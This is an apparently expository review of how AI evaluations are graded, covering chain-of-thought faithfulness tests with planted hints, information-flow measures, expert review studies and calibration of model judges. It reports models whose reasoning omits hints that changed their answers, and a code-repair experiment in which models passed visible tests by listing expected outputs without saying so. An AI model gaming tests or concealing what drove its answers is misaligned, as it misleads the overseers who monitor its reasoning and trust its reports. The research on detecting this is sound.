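- *Text patterns* search the reasoning for phrases such as "professor thinks" or "previous conversation". Any match counts as faithful. This gave a rate of 74.4%.
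- The *combined grader* also passes every match. Where nothing matches, three model judges read the reasoning and the majority decides. This gave 82.6%.
- *Claude Sonnet 4* read every case and decided whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning a reason for the answer. This gave 69.7%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, gives the judges' instructions. The panel of three and Sonnet received the same instructions, but the panel judged only the cases that the patterns had missed. The combined grader therefore mixes two standards. A mention of the hint is enough if a pattern catches it, but otherwise the hint has to be a reason for the answer. The panel could only add passes, so the combined grader could never score lower than the patterns alone. The patterns' rate of 74.4% is the least certain of the three, because the paper's own breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%.

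The combined grader and Sonnet were 12.9 points apart overall, but they disagreed on 27% of the cases. The combined grader alone passed 2,046 of these, and Sonnet alone passed the other 722. Cohen's kappa was only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Hint | Cases | Combined grader | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
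| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Data tags in the prompt list B as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The automatic grading system expects B | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Someone got B from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

Graders can produce similar rates and still disagree on many cases. For hints about the grading system, the graders disagreed on 19% of cases, but most of the disagreements cancelled out, so the rates are only 2.9 points apart. For professor hints, almost all the disagreements went one way, with 883 cases passed only by the combined grader and 2 passed only by Sonnet.

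The choice of grader also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the combined grader (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, though with 12 models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. Professor hints probably explain much of Qwen's drop, since Sonnet judged only 24.2% of Qwen's reasoning faithful on those, compared with 96.4% on hints about the grading system.

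### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Suppose a model must choose which of four metals has the lowest melting point. Without a hint, it correctly chooses tin. When given a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is lead, it chooses lead and writes: "The professor thinks it's lead. Let me check for myself. Lead is soft and easy to melt, so its melting point must be the lowest."

The text patterns pass this reasoning because it contains "professor thinks". A strict judge fails it because the stated reason is that lead is soft, and the professor appears only as someone to check. Both verdicts are correct under their own definitions. The patterns test whether the reasoning *mentions* the hint, and the judge tests whether it *relies* on the hint. Other wordings give other combinations:

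| What the model writes | Text patterns | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Lead is soft, so it melts first." | Fail | Fail |
| "The professor thinks it's lead. Let me check for myself." | Pass | Fail |
| "A Stanford professor would know, so it's lead." | Pass | Pass |
| "The note above settles it. It's lead." | Fail | Pass |

The patterns miss "the note above" because that phrase isn't on the list. This is a clear error, since the reasoning does mention the hint.

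Young's counts give a rough idea of how much of the gap is not due to different definitions. Reasoning that openly relies on a hint has to mention it, so if the graders made no mistakes, Sonnet would never pass a case that the combined grader fails. It did so 722 times. In those cases no pattern matched, and the panel and Sonnet gave different answers to the same question. So in at least 7% of all cases, something other than definitions caused the disagreement. One possible cause is that the panel received at most 4,000 characters of reasoning, while Sonnet received up to 8,000. Sonnet may also read too much into vague phrases. In an example Young gives, it took "expected format" as a reference to the data tags.

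The better definition depends on the purpose. Any mention of the hint helps a person looking for suspicious influences. But if the model switched from tin to lead because of the professor, "let me check for myself" is a misleading explanation, and a strict grader is right to fail it. An evaluator can also use both definitions. The judge in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) chooses between three labels: the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, mentions it without depending on it, or uses it as a reason.

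Results also depend on which text the grader reads. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers, and suggests that models systematically suppress them. A simpler explanation is that the models were instructed to give the final answer as a single letter.

### Why 39% and 75% can't be compared

In 2025 an Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young's figures for the same model are 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the combined grader. Much more than the grader differed between the studies:

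- *Hints.* Young's are more explicit. The professor hint, for example, adds that the question has a "well-established answer". More explicit hints may be easier to notice and mention.
- *Model version.* Young used a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, and Anthropic probably tested an earlier version.
- *Judge.* Both studies used a Claude Sonnet model, but with different instructions.
- *Cases.* The rate covers only answers that changed, so a different hint selects a different set of questions.
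- *Averaging.* In the 74.8%, hints that changed more answers count for more. Giving the five types equal weight lowers the figure to 66.6% without changing a single verdict.

Young's two papers describe the 39% differently, one as a rate for all hints and the other as a rate for hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree. If the second description is right, the closest figure from Young's data is Sonnet's 62.1% for professor hints. A fair comparison would require running the same grader on both sets of transcripts.

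Young recommends publishing the judge's full instructions and reporting the range of faithfulness rates from at least two graders. Adding a grader is affordable, since Sonnet judged all 10,276 cases for $48.99. But the true rate could lie outside that range if the graders share a weakness, and Young had no human labels to check the graders against.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) labeled 100 hint-influenced cases by hand. Their judge, a small open model, agreed with the labels 80% of the time. The published error rates imply that only 16 of the 100 traces disclosed the hint, so a judge that always answered "not disclosed" would have agreed 84% of the time. The small model found 5 of the 16 and wrongly marked 9 other traces as disclosing the hint, for a Youden's J of about 0.2. A judge based on GPT-4o wrongly marked only one trace but found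 just 4 of the 16. Disclosure rates from judges like these could be far too low.

### When the reasoning doesn't mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava's main objection is to the test itself. They argue that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. To check, they took reasoning that a model had written with a hint but that never mentioned it, and placed it after the original question with the hint removed. They then measured

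indirect effect = P(hinted option, with reasoning written under the hint) − P(hinted option, with the original reasoning)

With professor hints, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. In the metals example, a passage about how soft lead is could lead the model to choose lead even after the professor's hint was removed. So the reasoning influenced the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen. But a reader still wouldn't learn from the reasoning why the passage favoured lead, and the hint test is meant to check whether they would.

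They also sampled many answers to each question. With professor hints, one model disclosed the hint at least once in 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases. They take this as a sign that single explanations are incomplete, not necessarily unfaithful. However, a model that disclosed the hint in only 13% of attempts would also reach 89% after 16 (1 − 0.87^16), and someone monitoring a model usually has just one transcript to read.

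### Measuring how much the answer depends on the reasoning

Other researchers have tried to avoid verdicts on wording altogether. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat faithfulness as a question of how information gets from the prompt to the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, the information should pass through it. If the model takes a shortcut, the prompt affects the answer directly. They look for three properties:

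- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer.
- *Completeness*: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds little further information about the answer.
- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning would change the answer.

One measure of necessity, KL-Nec, compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to its reasoning:

KL-Nec = Σ p(answer | prompt, reasoning) × ln [p(answer | prompt, reasoning) / p(answer | prompt)]

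Suppose there are two options and the model gives "lead" a 90% probability when it can see its reasoning. If that falls to 50% when the researchers hide the reasoning, KL-Nec is 0.37. If it stays at 90%, KL-Nec is 0, which suggests the model didn't need the reasoning. Other measures use gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the text.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures by comparing two models on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four model judges, Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. A good measure should therefore rate Qwen as more faithful.

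| Measure | Property | More faithful model |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's uncertainty about the answer, given only the reasoning | Sufficiency | Qwen, as expected |
| Share of sensitivity that falls on the prompt | Completeness | Qwen, as expected |
| Share of sensitivity that falls on the reasoning | Necessity | Qwen, as expected |
| KL-Nec | Necessity | DeepSeek, the wrong way round |

The hint itself may explain the reversal. It stays in the prompt when the reasoning is hidden, so a model can still follow it to the same answer. KL-Nec is then low even if the model had openly stated in its reasoning that it was following the hint.

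The check only weakly supports the other measures, though. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of putting them in the right order. The check also used model judges' verdicts on disclosure as its standard, and verdicts of that kind varied a lot in Young's comparison.

A code-repair experiment in the same paper gives better evidence, because the shortcut can be seen in the program. Models learned to pass the visible tests by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the bug. After standard training, their reasoning almost never mentioned this. Three modified training methods made disclosure much more common and reduced the share of sensitivity that fell on the prompt. Jia and colleagues still describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive tests of what happens inside a model. The gradient measures require access to the model's internals,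 so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models.

A related measure also failed against human labels. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested step removal, which deletes one reasoning step at a time and records how much the probability of the answer changes. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a measure rates a random unfaithful trace as less faithful than a random faithful one. Step removal scored 0.349, where guessing would score 0.5, so it ranked about two pairs in three the wrong way round. Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can often reach the answer without one of its steps. An answer that survives step removal is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning was fake.

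GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, did much better at 0.782. It scored 0.830 on correct answers but only 0.679 on wrong ones, which accounted for 69% of the unfaithful reasoning. The human labels are also limited, because the annotators couldn't see inside the models either.

### What a single transcript can't show

The hint test assumes that one run with a hint and one without can reveal whether the hint changed the answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, instead ran each question 200 to 500 times in each condition on three small models. They attributed the hints to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. Even the dog's opinion made the suggested option more likely. For options that started with a probability between 10% and 90%, the average effect was roughly a constant shift in log-odds:

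ln(p / (1 − p)) with the hint ≈ ln(p / (1 − p)) without it + shift

Suppose the hint raises the probability of choosing lead from 30% to 60%, a shift of about 1.25 in log-odds. In 100 runs with the hint, the model chooses lead about 60 times, but it would have done so about 30 times anyway. The transcripts don't show whether the model would have chosen lead without the hint, so a grader can't know whether a particular transcript should have credited it.

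The usual test would also wrongly count some cases as influenced by the hint. With two independent runs, the model switches its answer to lead 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). If the hint had no effect, the model would still switch 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Young used the least random setting, which reduces this problem, but any added text can change a close decision. Repeated runs can measure a hint's average effect, but they take much more compute.

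In ordinary use, nobody plants the influence, so evaluators don't know what the reasoning should have disclosed, but they can still detect some contradictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models answered yes both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, and justified each answer. The study itself changes details of ordinary prompts to test whether a model's explanation predicts its behavior. Such experiments can show that a particular detail matters, but they can't rule out influences that nobody thought to vary. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that every current measure is a proxy as long as the model's underlying reasoning is unknown.

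## Expert reviewers as graders: code maintainers, professionals and researchers

Evaluators usually check a cheap grader by comparing its grades with those of experts. Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to put in a test or a rubric, such as a legal argument that relies on a repealed law. In some fields, their decision is also the result that matters. For example, a patch becomes part of an open-source project only when a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project's code, agrees to merge it.

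Expert reviewers' time is expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI-made work with an expert's, and one comparison took over an hour on average. Testing one model took nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. If experts made each comparison separately at $100 an hour, that would cost about $200,000.

Experts also disagree. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades fell within a point of the answer's mean grade.

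### Agreement and chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two maintainers review the same 100 patches:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| A rejects | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 15 = 70 patches. But two people who each accepted 70% of patches at random would both accept 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and both reject 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree 58% of the time without reading any code. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

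κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The same 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40 if each maintainer accepts half of the patches, but only 0.06 if each accepts 80%.

Kappa treats the two raters equally, whereas Youden's J treats one rater's verdicts as correct. A high kappa doesn't prove that the verdicts are correct, because two experts with the same training can make the same mistake. A low kappa can come from carelessness, an unclear question or a real difference of opinion.

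### Would a maintainer merge it?

In March 2026 METR published a study of AI patches for SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that uses hidden tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. For each one, they could accept it or request changes, and they gave a reason.

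METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Most of the rejected ones were probably close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready. Standards may also have changed since the projects merged them.

METR used this result as a baseline:

adjusted score = share of patches accepted / 0.68

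If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. METR counted any AI patch that failed the tests as rejected. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

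Dividing by 0.68 assumes that inconsistent reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If maintainers also accept some bad patches, the adjusted scores are still too high. But maintainers may also have accepted some of the human patches because they recognised them from their own projects. The baseline should then be lower than 68%, and the AI patches' scores should be raised by more.

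When METR instead counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% ready, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. Pickiness about finishing touches therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap.

The maintainers rejected patches for two kinds of reasons. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had accepted wrong solutions. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests weren't meant to check for that, so these rejections show a limit on what the benchmark measures rather than a mistake in its grading. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models. The acceptance rate barely changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many failures became less serious, with poor code quality as the only problem instead of failed tests.

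The choice of grader strongly affects METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes with the tests as grader and about 8 minutes with the maintainers. Both figures are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are short and similar in length.

With four reviewers, one person's standards can strongly affect the results. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

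METR lists other limits. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automated checks. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The gap also seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but that trend mostly disappeared when METR included only the models that were the best at their release. All five models are now more than a year old, so the study can't show how large the gap is for current ones.

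### One wrong rejection in 27

The maintainers also reviewed 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one of those issues, which suggests that the tests rarely reject good work. Yet a month earlier, OpenAI had found material flaws, mostly unfair tests, in 82 of the 138 problems it audited from the same benchmark.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are concentrated among such problems. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and some of the models that wrote them were much weaker. The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a valid solution, while the maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch was good, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad.

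A rough calculation shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose the tests reject every correct fix on 16.4% of tasks (OpenAI's 82 out of 500), and a model can write a correct fix for half of all tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, it fails the 164 with unfair tests and half of the other 836, for a total of 582. In 82 of these failures, or 14%, the model's fix was correct. Before any adjustment, the maintainers accepted only a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests, so they would probably accept a similar share of these correct fixes. They would then accept one or two of every 27 failed patches, and METR found one. METR's sample is also tiny, so the 95% interval for the share accepted runs from about 0.1% to 19%.

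### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

Maintainers either accept or reject a code change, but for a slide deck or a nursing care plan, it is often easier to judge which of two versions is better. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses such comparisons. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. The main results cover a public subset of 220 tasks.

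A grader from the same occupation sees the request, the reference files and unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks them and explains the ranking. The grader knows the job and spends about an hour grading, unlike a visitor voting on a chatbot's answer. The comparison isn't perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

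The human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with them 66% of the time. Chance agreement is 50% if there are no ties and each side wins half of the comparisons, which gives kappas of 0.42 and 0.32. The 5-point difference is then about a quarter of the 21 points by which the human graders' agreement exceeds chance.

An agreement of 71% doesn't mean that each grader is right 71% of the time. Suppose every comparison has a correct verdict, and each grader independently reaches it with probability q. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

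agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For an agreement of 71%, q is about 82%. A majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time, so it makes sense to collect several verdicts on each piece of work, as OpenAI did. Under the same assumptions, the automated grader is right about 75% of the time, but running it three times would help much less because it would tend to repeat its mistakes. The calculation is also optimistic about people, because if graders disagree because some value layout and others value brevity, there may be no single correct verdict.

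OpenAI offers the automated grader as a cheaper substitute for human experts, but still recommends using the experts. The experts' explanations are also useful because they show why models lost. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they didn't follow instructions. OpenAI then told GPT-5 to check its files by rendering them as images, among other things. This removed the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

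OpenAI called the 2025 release GDPval-v0, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the paper's results, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Current models are much more capable, so that figure is of little use for judging them.

Winning a comparison doesn't show that the work is good enough to use, as with votes on chatbots' answers. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GDPval gives the model all the context in a single request, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues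 found that models did worse when the request contained less context.

### TASTE: judging research proposals

Graders can't run a test on a research proposal, and the results of the research may be years away. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field graded them.

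1. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, and stated whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong.
2. They split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues then checked how often each researcher's preferences between proposals were shared by the two researchers in the other pair. These two had not taken part in the discussion, so persuasion could not have raised the agreement.

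| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

At first the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and strong confidence with raising agreement to 68%. The table supports the value of strong confidence better than that of discussion, because agreement across all confidence levels fell slightly after the discussions. Among strong-confidence preferences, agreement rose by 9 points, but a difference of that size could easily be chance with 76 comparisons before and 65 after.

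A model sorted the reasons for the disagreements into categories, using recordings of the discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 20% the text was confusing, the researchers were unsure how far a proposal had to answer the question, or one of them didn't know about earlier work. More careful reading and clearer instructions could fix most of these. But careful experts can still disagree about what would happen, such as whether a technique would generalise, which accounted for 23% of cases, and about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, which accounted for 21%.

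The benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, reported strong confidence in both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a human would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair. The proposal with the higher score matched the benchmark's label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. These figures measure agreement between researchers when one of them sees a large difference, and don't apply to proposals in general.

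The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Most of the others scored close to chance, which is 50%, and the lowest scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, 41% may be bad luck, but a score far below chance would mean that a model consistently prefers what researchers reject.

The models' errors came partly from judging proposals by how well they answered the question that had prompted them. The instructions told graders and models alike not to focus on this, but models often did so when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the overall 60% comes from the same runs, it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by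 17 points. Some of the gap between models and researchers may therefore reflect this habit more than poor judgement of research.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 enough time, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The ten-minute figure matches the published schedule, which allowed 150 minutes of reading and discussion for every 15 proposals. Even at that pace, the labels took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final benchmark. Giving each proposal an hour would have taken six times as long.

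Scoring by agreement also penalises a model for seeing a flaw the researchers missed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this by grading research decisions on their results. A model designs experiments for a fixed research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best human expert on that task. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the experts, though the 95% interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times. This doesn't contradict the TASTE results, because TasteVal supplies the problem and tests how well a model investigates it. TASTE also covers whether the problem is worth investigating, which an experiment of a few days can't settle.

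### Can a judge replace a reviewer?

When experts disagree this much, a model judge can't match all of them, and a fair standard is whether it does as well as one more expert would. The *alt-test*, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks this as follows:

1. Set one reviewer aside, say Anna.
2. For each answer that Anna graded, see whether her grade or the judge's is closer to the other reviewers' grades.
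3. Count the judge as beating Anna if its share of wins is reliably higher than hers minus a margin, ε. The margin favours the judge because it costs less.
4. Repeat this for every reviewer. The *winning rate*, ω, is the share of reviewers that the judge beats. It passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Nagl and colleagues applied the test to German law. Their tasks ask for a full written solution to a legal case that must name the relevant rule, explain its conditions, apply each one to the facts and reach a conclusion. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each solution out of 100 by comparing it with a reference solution. To check the judge, five human reviewers graded 45 solutions, with three reviewers for each, without knowing how each solution had been produced. People had written 15 of the solutions alone and 15 with AI help, and models had written the other 15.

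The judge looked good on ordinary measures of agreement. Its pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60 with the reviewers' average, and its scores differed from that average by a mean of 10.8 points. The three human scores for a solution typically spanned 23.9 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a fourth reviewer would differ from the average of the three by about 13 points, so the judge was at least as close to that average as a typical human reviewer.

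With ε set at 0.15, GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five reviewers on the human-written solutions and passed with an ω of 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 did equally well. The other four judges failed, two of them one reviewer short of passing.

These results are very uncertain because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the solutions in a test, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. Suppose the judge is closer than Anna on 11 of 20 answers. Its share of wins is 0.55 and hers is 0.45. That is well above the 0.30 the judge needs, but 20 answers are too few to rule out luck, so the test doesn't count this as beating her, though it would if the judge won 55 out of 100. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's ω runs from 0.15 to 0.95, which includes both a clear failure and an almost perfect pass.

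Nagl and colleagues also ran a version of the test that compares how far the judge's and the reviewers' grades are from the grade given by the person who wrote the task. GPT-5.4-mini again passed on human-written solutions, with a winning rate of 0.60, but on model-written ones it beat none of the five reviewers. All six judges had a lower winning rate on model-written solutions than on human-written ones. Family bias is an unlikely explanation, because it should have caused the largest drop in judges from the same family as the models that wrote the solutions.

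A more plausible explanation is that models reach conclusions by routes that the reference solution doesn't take. A human expert can follow an unfamiliar argument and decide whether it works, while the judge may rely more on the reference. The scores for separate qualities fit this explanation. On whether the result was correct, the correlation between judge and reviewers was 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.62 for model-written ones, and it fell at least as much on spotting the legal issues and on knowledge of doctrine. Fluent writing could also play a part, since it can hide a missing step. Nagl and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

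The small sample probably contributed too. There were fifteen model-written solutions with three reviews each, so each reviewer graded about nine on average. To count as beating a reviewer on nine answers, a judge has to be closer than the reviewer on about seven. A judge that was only as good as the reviewers would usually fail. The result therefore doesn't prove that the judge is worse than a human on model-written answers, but it doesn't support replacing the human there either.

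The judge may still be good enough to rank systems. When Nagl and colleagues had each of the other five judges grade the 12 systems they compared, the resulting rankings correlated with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 to 0.97. However, all six judges could be making the same errors, and only human grades can reveal that. Additional human reviews of model-written solutions would be the most useful, since models write most of the solutions the judge grades.

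## Measuring and correcting a model judge's errors

Comparing a model judge's grades with human grades can show what kinds of errors the judge makes and how often it makes them. If the errors are consistent, an evaluator can measure them on a small set of human-graded outputs and correct the judge's scores on the rest.

### Severity

People often check a judge by its correlation with human scores, which measures whether the judge gives its higher scores to the same outputs as people do. The correlation doesn't change if the judge takes 100 points off every score. Research on exam marking uses a separate term, *severity*, for how harshly a grader marks on average compared with a reference.

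*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how severely 12 models graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Examiners mark these essays out of 1,000. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, and each model graded every essay three times. The table shows five of the 12 models. The last column is calculated from the two error figures, because the square of the typical error equals the square of the average difference plus the square of the remaining error.

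| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Typical error | Typical error without the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the judges' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error, but adding 189 points to each of its scores would make its error the smallest. The corrected errors are too close together to identify the best judge, but they show that severity alone is a poor reason to reject one.

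The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and nobody knows how consistent those markers were. That makes the zero point uncertain but doesn't affect the 219-point spread between judges. In a second set of 1,400 English essays, each essay had been marked by two trained people. Their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will span a wider range than two people, but even after allowing for that, the judges varied 8 to 15 times as much.

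How harshly a judge grades also depends on the rubric's wording. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the judges' order from harshest to most lenient changed considerably for the English one but very little for the Portuguese one.

### New versions and repeated calls

A new version of a judge can change every score. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays:

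| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 mid-year, its students' scores would fall by 13% of the scale even if their writing had not changed. The two Sonnet upgrades moved scores in opposite directions, so the next upgrade might raise them.

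The effect on a pass rate can be much larger. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe what happened at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, when a vendor updated one of its judges. The pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the company had to investigate before it could confirm that the judge had changed, not the product.

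A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate either. Yang, Hou and Yang compared successive releases of MiniMax's models on four sets of human-labelled judgments and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a clear gain.

Repeating a call doesn't correct severity either. If a judge takes off 189 points every time, the average of 100 calls is also 189 points too low. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls were enough to make each judge's scores fairly repeatable. Much of the remaining variation came from the randomness setting, which an evaluator can turn down. Accuracy was harder to achieve, and the best judge matched the human scores more closely than the two trained people matched each other on only one of four sets of English essays.

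### Anchor essays

After the preregistered analysis, Sunkavalli tested some remedies. The simplest uses *anchor essays*, a small set that people have already scored. The judge scores the same essays, and the evaluator subtracts the average difference from all the judge's other scores. Averaged over the judges, this reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Ten anchors gave about three quarters of the improvement that 100 did, though with so few an unlucky sample can do more harm.

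Fitting a straight line from the judge's scores to the human ones reduced the error a little further, to 154. A more flexible method that matched the two distributions of scores did worse, at 178, because it also fitted the noise in a small sample.

Most of the error remained, because the judges and the human markers disagreed about particular essays as well as about the general standard. Measured against the human scores at a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction and wrongly passed 1%. With 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so total errors fell from 57% of essays to 26%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

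A single correction also assumes that a judge is equally harsh on weak and strong work. On two of the four English sets, the judges were harsher on the stronger essays, and on another they were harsher on the weaker ones. Anchors should therefore cover the whole range of quality and share the task and rubric of the essays to be graded.

The evaluator can use the same anchors to detect a version change by rescoring them on a schedule and comparing the new scores with the stored ones. In Sunkavalli's simulations, rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Recalibrating the new version on 100 human-scored essays removed the artificial 133-point fall on average, though scores in any one deployment were typically still off by about 7 points.

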